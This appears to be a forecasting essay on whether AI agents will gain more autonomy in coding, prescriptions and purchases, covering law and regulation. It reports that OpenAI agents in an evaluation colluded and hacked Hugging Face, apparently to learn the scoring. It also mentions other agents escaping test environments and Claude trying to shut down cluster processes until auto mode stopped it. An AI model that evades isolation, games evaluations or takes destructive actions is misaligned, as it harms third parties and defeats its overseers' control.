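Utah has expanded its program faster than other states have copied it. It approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In it, health law professor Michelle Mello warns that one approval tends to lead quickly to others. Nolla's approval came within a year of Doctronic's. A third refill company, August AI, has approval but had not started by early October. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 more proposals.

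Elsewhere, Texas and Wyoming have waived some rules for AI. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, but in November it was still only planning to expand beyond Utah.

A permanent license would need a statute. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would create a "board of autonomous medical practice", and PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes a similar bill in Idaho. By mid-2026, only seven state legislatures were still in session, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Iowa's and Idaho's were not among them, so both bills had probably failed for the year.

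Federal law is the larger uncertainty. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have authority over software that makes medical decisions. The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorized any AI chatbot, but it has signaled that it will mostly not intervene. The pilots can therefore run, though a new administration could reverse the policy without a new law.

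At least two federal bills would go further. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had cleared it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let AI developers seek waivers of federal rules lasting up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Both bills predate Doctronic's agreement, so neither is a response to Utah's results.

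### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

An agent that spends money needs the cooperation of a bank, a card network and a seller. In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa both announced programs for purchases by agents. In each program, the agent gets a token that substitutes for the card number. The network can restrict or cancel the token, and the cardholder can set spending limits.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, provides proof that a customer consented to a purchase. A customer who is present digitally signs the final contents of the basket, while one who will be absent signs an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. It has therefore been technically possible for more than a year for agents to buy things without a person approving each purchase.

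The legal route is less clear. US law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use of a credit card at $50. For debit cards, the cap is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing, and $500 after that. If the customer ignores a bank statement for 60 days, some later losses have no cap. These limits protect customers when a thief uses their card details.

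Rules on unauthorized payments fit an agent's mistakes badly. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a flight to Portland, Oregon, and it books one to Portland, Maine. The customer gave the agent access to the card, so the bank can argue that the payment was authorized. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, payments by someone to whom the customer has given access generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise. The rule was written with people in mind, and how it applies to software that exceeds its instructions is unsettled.

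Sellers also have reason to be cautious, because card networks' rules usually make them bear the loss when a thief shops online with a stolen card. If the card's bank has verified the buyer, the bank usually bears the loss instead. OpenAI's Wallet requires a face scan before each payment, which gives everyone evidence that the customer agreed. Clear rules on who pays for an agent's errors would be a better sign that this requirement is about to loosen than a more capable model would be.

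### Trading and financial advice

US financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded the firms the agency regulates that their obligations are the same whether or not they use AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and that their decisions can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms track what agents do, limit their access and decide where a person must be involved.

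These are suggestions, but the rules behind them are binding. Under the Market Access Rule, a broker must check an agent's orders as it would any other program's. A company paid to give personal advice on securities generally has to register as an investment adviser and act in the client's interest, even if software writes the advice.

In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule requiring brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that steers investors' behavior. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but as with Regulation AT, the withdrawal did not relax any existing restriction.

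Brokers may not need the SEC's permission to offer trading agents. A broker can connect an agent to customers' accounts when its lawyers are satisfied with the controls, so brokers' terms are a better basis than SEC decisions for forecasting when agents will be allowed to trade.

### Websites that bar agents

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, disagree over whether an AI agent with a customer's permission to shop on Amazon also needs Amazon's. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, arguing that Perplexity violated federal and California laws on computer access because the agent used Amazon's site without its authorization and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

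On March 9, 2026, 125 days after Amazon sued, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The judge found that the agent probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

The case could restrict agents more widely than any single company's policy, because many sites have terms against automated access. If Amazon wins, an agent will need the site's permission as well as the customer's to shop in the customer's account, and the site can refuse for commercial reasons unrelated to safety. If Perplexity wins, shops could still try to block agents by technical means. Amazon and other large sellers can also make deals with particular developers, which would relax the restriction for some agents without a ruling.

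### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

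| Who responded | What they did | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extended monitoring to all training by reinforcement learning, and all evaluations, of its most capable models | By October |
| European Commission | Reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models | By mid-October |
| California | Sued OpenAI | November 16 |

Of the three changes, only OpenAI's had limited agents by early December, and it took at most about three months. Even in this case, the cause is uncertain. METR reported in October that its researchers and those from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. When they began, the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Their findings may have contributed to OpenAI's change as much as the break-in did.

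The new monitoring applies inside OpenAI. It did not reduce what customers' agents could do, and developers kept loosening the limits on such agents in August and September.

California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways within days because Waymo operates under a permit the department can change. No American agency issues a general permit for AI agents, so California had to go to court. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A lawsuit doesn't restrict anything until a judge issues an order or the parties settle, and either can take years.

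### Europe's powers and Britain's proposal

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

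Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such tests as research. The exemption covers work on a system before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they meant the tests to stay in the laboratory, and the Commission can answer that the tests did not stay there. A formal investigation looks likely within months, but an order restricting a model looks much less likely, because the Commission would first have to decide whether the exemption applies.

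Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The requirement would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that writes code.

This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to delay it by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

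Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It does require makers to guard against people's tendency to trust automated output too much, a weakness that Anthropic's experiment with paid testers exposed. A company using a system like auto mode might therefore comply if someone competent could watch it and step in.

Britain's proposal is at the earliest stage. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. The most likely result in 2027 is a statement of principles,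 which would not by itself remove any of agents' existing permissions.

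## Forecasting the next permissions for AI agents

A developer can change what its coding agent does by default without asking anyone. AI can renew prescriptions in a second state only if that state agrees, and only a legislature or regulator can require human approval for agents' purchases. The three forecasts below, one for each of these decisions, start from December 8, 2026. Each forecast's range covers the probabilities a careful forecaster could reach from the same facts with a different reference class or different adjustments.

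### What has already happened

If "leading" is read broadly, Cursor has already settled the question of whether another leading developer will make an automated check its default. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* announced such a check for its coding tool, and vibecodehq, a site about AI coding, dates the release to May 29, 2026. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor's documentation listed the check as the default by June 23, more than seven weeks before Anthropic made the same change. Cursor is hard to dismiss as a minor company, since SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of it in August, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Forecasters therefore have to name developers that have not yet changed their default.

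On prescriptions, Doctronic was still working only in Utah in November. Even there, doctors were approving every renewal in advance as late as July.

The question about purchases could resolve Yes because of an old law. Since September 2019, European payment rules have generally required "strong customer authentication" (two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone) for online payments. Small payments and some payments a seller collects under an earlier agreement are exempt. A question about "human approval" therefore has to specify a rule written for software agents.

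All three questions count only changes that take effect after December 8. If a named developer turns out to have changed its default before then, it drops off the list.

### Will another developer stop asking?

> Between December 8, 2026 and December 7, 2027 (UTC), will OpenAI, GitHub or Amazon make automated checks the default in its coding agent, instead of having a person approve each action?

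The products are Codex, GitHub Copilot and Kiro. The default is what a paying individual customer in the United States gets without choosing a setting, and it must last 30 days within the period. A default that an employer sets for its own staff does not count. The check may pass doubtful actions to a person. The developers' published documentation determines the answer. Google's coding agents could be added once somebody confirms what they do by default.

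OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon each released a check that users had to turn on. OpenAI released its version in late April, and on October 6 the head of Codex said that users still had to enable it in their settings (Sina Finance, 2026). Microsoft's GitHub made its version generally available on October 26 (GitHub, 2026). Amazon released its version, which uses an Anthropic model, on November 10, according to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026).

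The best reference class is the time between a check's release as an option and its adoption as the default. It has only five cases, but in each the same kind of company makes the same decision about nearly the same technology.

| Product | Optional check released | Became the default | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | May 29, 2026 | By June 23 | At most 25 days |
| Claude Code | March 25, 2026 | August 14 | 142 days |
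| Codex | About April 23, 2026 | Not by October 6 | At least 166 days (censored) |
| GitHub Copilot | October 26, 2026 | Not at release | Censored |
| Kiro | November 10, 2026 | Not at release | Censored |

If the last three were still optional on December 8, the five products had waited a total of 467 days and two had changed. The three named developers have a combined 1,095 days of waiting in the coming year. Averaging over the uncertainty in the rate, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − (467/1,562)², or 91%. Cursor may have planned the default from the start, which would make its wait weak evidence, and excluding it lowers the chance to 71%. A starting probability of 80% is roughly halfway between the two estimates.

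The safety data lower this estimate a little. The Trajectory Labs tests that Anthropic paid for also covered Codex. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of the attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 19.03% without it. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, but Anthropic's recent models did better with no check. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks.

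Codex users also have fewer approval prompts to complain about. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, while Auto-review did so three times. Kiro asked before 15.8% of its actions, about twice the rate for Codex with manual approval in that sample. Yet only 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with all approvals turned off, compared with a quarter in Claude Code before its default changed. Together with the attack results, this evidence lowers the forecast by about 5 percentage points.

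Pricing and OpenAI's own use of the check raise the forecast by 5 points. Anthropic stopped charging most of its customers for the check on the day it announced the new default. In October, OpenAI made Auto-review free for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, which removes one obstacle, though Amazon still charges. Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, called the check a "safer default" in April, when most Codex desktop use inside the company already went through it.

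Incidents lower the forecast by 5 percentage points, because OpenAI faces a lawsuit and probably a European investigation over agents that escaped their tests. The reduction is small because Anthropic extended auto mode even after an attack on it was published. Politics does not change the forecast, since no outside body has to agree. The result is 75%, with a range of 55% to 90%.

### Will a second state let AI renew prescriptions?

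> Between December 8, 2026 and December 31, 2028, will a US state other than Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy?

The permission must be usable right away, so an agreement that drops advance approval only after a supervised stage counts on the day that stage ends. The question is resolved using state documents. It can resolve Yes even if prescriptions are reviewed after they go out or the permission excludes controlled substances.

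California got its first paid driverless robotaxi service about 20 months after Arizona, but one gap is too little evidence for a forecast. Bank branching laws are a better reference class because each state decided for itself and because small banks, like doctors today, had income to protect. Of the 39 states in Kroszner and Strahan's study, 36 relaxed their laws after an average wait of about 16 years, a rate of roughly 5.8% per state per year.

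Five states look like candidates to copy Utah. Doctronic has talked to Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have waived other rules for AI, and bills on autonomous medical practice came up in Iowa and Idaho. Utah's supervised stage had lasted 255 days by July and was still going, so a state that copies Utah would have to act at least 255 days before the deadline. That leaves 499 days for a state to act, and the chance that at least one of the five does so in time is 33%.

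The choice of states affects the forecast far more than the formula does. Counting only Arizona gives 8%, and counting all 49 states gives 98%. Five is reasonable because a state with no waiver, bill or known applicant would have more steps to complete first, but ten would also be defensible.

Utah's data should not change the estimate. Good results would help a company apply elsewhere, but the doctors who judged the AI mostly saw only the information it had collected. The risk of incidents lowers the estimate by 5 points, because one serious injury in Utah would give medical boards in other states a strong argument for refusing. The estimate goes back up 5 points because an agency can issue a waiver without the legislative vote that the bank laws needed, and because the FDA has signaled that it will mostly not intervene. The final probability is 33%, with a range of 15% to 55%. If the question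 also required that doctors stop reviewing every renewal afterwards, 25% would be more sensible.

### Will the law require people to approve purchases?

> Between December 8, 2026 and December 31, 2028, will a law or regulation take effect in the United States, a US state or the European Union that requires a person to approve each purchase an AI agent makes for a consumer?

The rule must refer to AI agents or to software acting for a customer. It may exempt purchases below a threshold of $500 or less. A law in one state is enough, but card networks' contracts and the law of a single EU country do not count. The question resolves according to the official text and its effective date.

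Automated trading is the natural reference class here, because authorities mostly added limits to an activity that had started without permission. Those limits rarely required human approval. Of 13 imposed since 1988, from the first collar to India's rules for retail algorithms, only that collar routed orders back through people, and it lapsed after six months. The others used automatic checks, pauses, reporting or caps.

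A Yes is even less likely because new rules take time to apply. The five US limits prompted by the flash crash and Knight Capital took 40, 434, 1,068, 1,068 and 1,189 days. Suppose an incident involving agents' purchases were certain to happen and equally likely on any day of the period. A rule as slow as one of those five would then apply before the deadline 27% of the time. Multiplying that 27% by 1/13 gives 2%.

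That figure assumes an incident, so it should fall by about a point. Data on how well people check agents are mostly inconclusive. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, which is a reason not to rely on human approval, but a shopper checking a $900 total has an easier job than a tester reading code. Politics adds 5 points, because fifty state legislatures can act, some within a single session, and a law requiring a tap on a screen would sound reasonable to many voters. OpenAI's Wallet already works that way, so a law would require little change from the company, but it would also seem less urgent. The final probability is 6%, with a range of 2% to 15%.

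| Step | Coding default | Prescriptions | Purchase rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 80% | 33% | 2% | Calculated, from cases chosen by judgement |
| Safety data | −5 | 0 | 0 | Judgement |
| Incidents | −5 | −5 | −1 | Judgement |
| Politics and procedure | 0 | +5 | +5 | Judgement |
| Pricing and the company's own plans | +5 | 0 | 0 | Judgement |
| Final probability | 75% | 33% | 6% | Sum of the rows above |
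| Range | 55–90% | 15–55% | 2–15% | Judgement |

### What would change the forecasts

All the new probabilities in this table are judgements. They assume that the event happens soon and that nothing else has changed.

| Event | Forecast affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GitHub or Amazon announces a date for the new default | Coding | 75% to 97% |
| An attack through an automated check harms many customers | Coding | 75% to 60% |
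| Anthropic goes back to manual approval by default | Coding | 75% to 40% |
| Another state signs an agreement like Utah's | Prescriptions | 33% to 65% |
| Utah ends advance approval for one group of drugs | Prescriptions | 33% to 40% |
| An AI renewal seriously injures a patient | Prescriptions | 33% to 20% |
| The FDA decides that these systems need its clearance | Prescriptions | 33% to 12% |
| A bill that fits the question passes one chamber of a state legislature | Purchases | 6% to 15% |
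| Agents make thousands of unwanted purchases in one episode | Purchases | 6% to 12% |
| Congress bars states from regulating AI agents | Purchases | 6% to 2% |

### How far the analogy goes

The question about AI prescribing most closely resembles the historical cases. Utah approves companies one at a time while bills for a permanent license stall, much as the FAA issued drone waivers for years without finishing Part 108. Human supervision also decreases in stages, as it did for Waymo.

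Coding agents resemble cars, drones and trading systems less closely. The table shows which way each difference shifts the forecasts, compared with forecasts taken directly from those systems.

| Difference | Coding default | Prescriptions | Purchase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer often grants the permission and profits from it | Up | No change | Slightly up |
| A permission can change overnight | Up | No change | Slightly down |
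| Each new model weakens the earlier safety record | Slightly down | Down | Slightly up |
| Many copies can fail at once | Down | Down | Up |
| Much use is private | Up | No change | Down |

Developers' interests matter most for the default permissions of coding agents, because the company that gains from fewer interruptions also decides whether to keep them. Tesla similarly chose when to remove its safety monitors, but it needed the state's permission to run driverless taxis in California. Developers' visible self-interest might also make lawmakers more eager to act on purchases by agents.

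Software permissions can widen quickly. Cursor's *Run modes* describes a stricter setting, Allowlist, in which only actions the user has already approved run without asking. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the company's forum, a user complained that this setting kept switching back to Auto-review. The cause was a pre-ticked box on the card that asks for permission to run a command. Approving one command without unticking the box changed the mode for later commands too. No regulator's procedure relaxes a restriction this way. A company can tighten permissions just as fast, restoring approval requirements within hours of a scandal, which makes a law on purchases less necessary.

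An AI agent's failure can also affect more systems than one car's mistake. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, but auto mode stopped it. If thousands of customers run the same model, one hidden weakness can affect them all on the same day. That raises the chance that restrictions will be tightened again, so the coding question requires the default to last 30 days.

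Private use of AI agents hides both relaxed restrictions and accidents. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic published the figure. A firm whose agent deletes its files may be embarrassed enough to keep quiet, whereas a self-driving car that makes a mistake in a construction zone has witnesses. Base rates from public records therefore understate how often users loosen limits and how often something goes wrong.

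### When a new model replaces the old one

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode. If those were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% by the rule of three. But the testers used 72 scenarios and repeated each ten times. If a model that resists a scenario once will always resist it, there were only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%.

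If the developer replaces the model, a forecaster who gives the old results a quarter of their weight has the equivalent of 18 scenarios, and the bound rises to about 15%. The choice of a quarter is a judgement, as it was for Waymo's earlier software. The results were already partly out of date when Anthropic published them on August 7, because the testers had used the versions available on July 17 and OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

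Developers can replace the lost evidence with little effort, however. A company can run 720 attacks again before it releases a model, while a robotaxi company in California must drive 25,000 more test miles for certain changes. Evidence about rare failures in real work is harder to replace, because such failures appear only after many customers have used the new model for some time. New models should therefore barely delay a developer's choice of default, but they could considerably delay a state in relaxing its restrictions. Patients in Utah completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. If the state made Doctronic repeat 250 supervised renewals in each drug group after every model change, most groups might never leave the first stage.

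### Are these the wrong histories?

The best argument against using the histories of cars, drones and trading to forecast permissions for AI agents is that they would have failed the one test coding agents have provided so far. Authorities removed trading limits at a rate of about 2.4% a year. In March 2026, a forecaster using that rate would have given Anthropic a 1% chance of making auto mode its default by August 14. Anthropic did so, and Cursor moved even faster. A setting in a programmer's terminal also lacks three features that were usually present in the histories: an outside authority stood between a company and the public, a mistake could kill a bystander, and the public could see the result.

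This argument is right about the trading rate, which covers limits that perhaps nobody asked to remove, but it does not rule out every case in the histories. Releasing an optional check is more like filing an application, since the company has built what it needs and one body will decide. CPUC staff took an average of 98 days to approve Waymo's expansions. At that rate, Anthropic had a 77% chance of making the change by August 14. Matching cases by procedure would have worked much better than matching by technology, though it is easier to pick the right match after the event.

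Default security settings in software are another possible reference class. Windows XP went on sale in October 2001 with a firewall that was normally off, and Microsoft turned it on by default in August 2004, about 34 months later. Windows Vista, released in January 2007, asked users to approve so many actions that Microsoft reduced the default number of requests 33 months later, in Windows 7. Two changes in 67 months imply a 58% chance that at least one of the three coding agents changes within a year.

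That is near the bottom of the range for the coding question. It may be too low, because Microsoft tied such changes to major releases in those years, while coding agents now get updates every few days. It may also be too high, because people forget the defaults that did not change. Such changes do not always last. In 2022 Microsoft started blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet, reversed the decision after complaints, and restored the block within weeks.

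Security defaults are a poor reference class for the other two questions, which depend on a state government or a legislature changing the law rather than on a software update.

### Updating and scoring

Forecasters should update their forecasts even when nothing happens. If the 75% forecast for coding agents assumes a constant rate, then after six months without a change, the chance of one in the remaining six months falls to 50%. The prescription forecast should also fall as time passes without a change, but mostly around the dates when states can act.

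| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| First week of each month | Default settings in Codex, GitHub Copilot and Kiro |
| January to May 2027 | Legislative sessions, especially in Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Texas and Wyoming |
| June 8, 2027 | If no default has changed, lower the coding forecast to about 50% |
| October 2027 | Whether Utah extends Doctronic's pilot again, and for which drugs |
| December 7, 2027 | Resolve the coding question |
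| January to May 2028 | Legislative sessions again, with effective dates for any law on purchases |
| April 20, 2028 | After this date, a new agreement with a supervised stage as long as Utah's would come too late |
| December 31, 2028 | Resolve the other two questions |

Forecasters should update their probabilities on the same day as an announcement, court order or serious accident. They should record the old probability, the new one and the reason for the change, so that they can later see which kinds of news deserved more weight.

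The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the results, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If a coding default changes but the other two events don't happen, the final forecasts will score (0.25² + 0.33² + 0.06²)/3, or 0.058.

| Coding, prescriptions, purchases | Final probabilities | Starting probabilities | 50% each time |
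|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, No, No | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| No, Yes, No | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.25 |

In the first case, the adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse. In the second, they helped, but the forecaster would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. Neither result would prove much. Even if 75%, 33% and 6% are exactly right, the expected average score is 0.155, and any difference in scores over three questions would be mostly luck. To learn whether the adjustments are worth making, a forecaster would need to score the starting and final probabilities separately over several dozen questions.

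Updating a forecast also affects its score. Suppose the coding forecast stays at 75% for 182 days, drops to 50% on June 8, and a default changes 88 days later. The average score over the 270 days is (182 × 0.0625 + 88 × 0.25)/270, or 0.124. Leaving the forecast at 75% would have scored better, at 0.0625, but if no default had changed all year, it would have scored worse than dropping to 50%.
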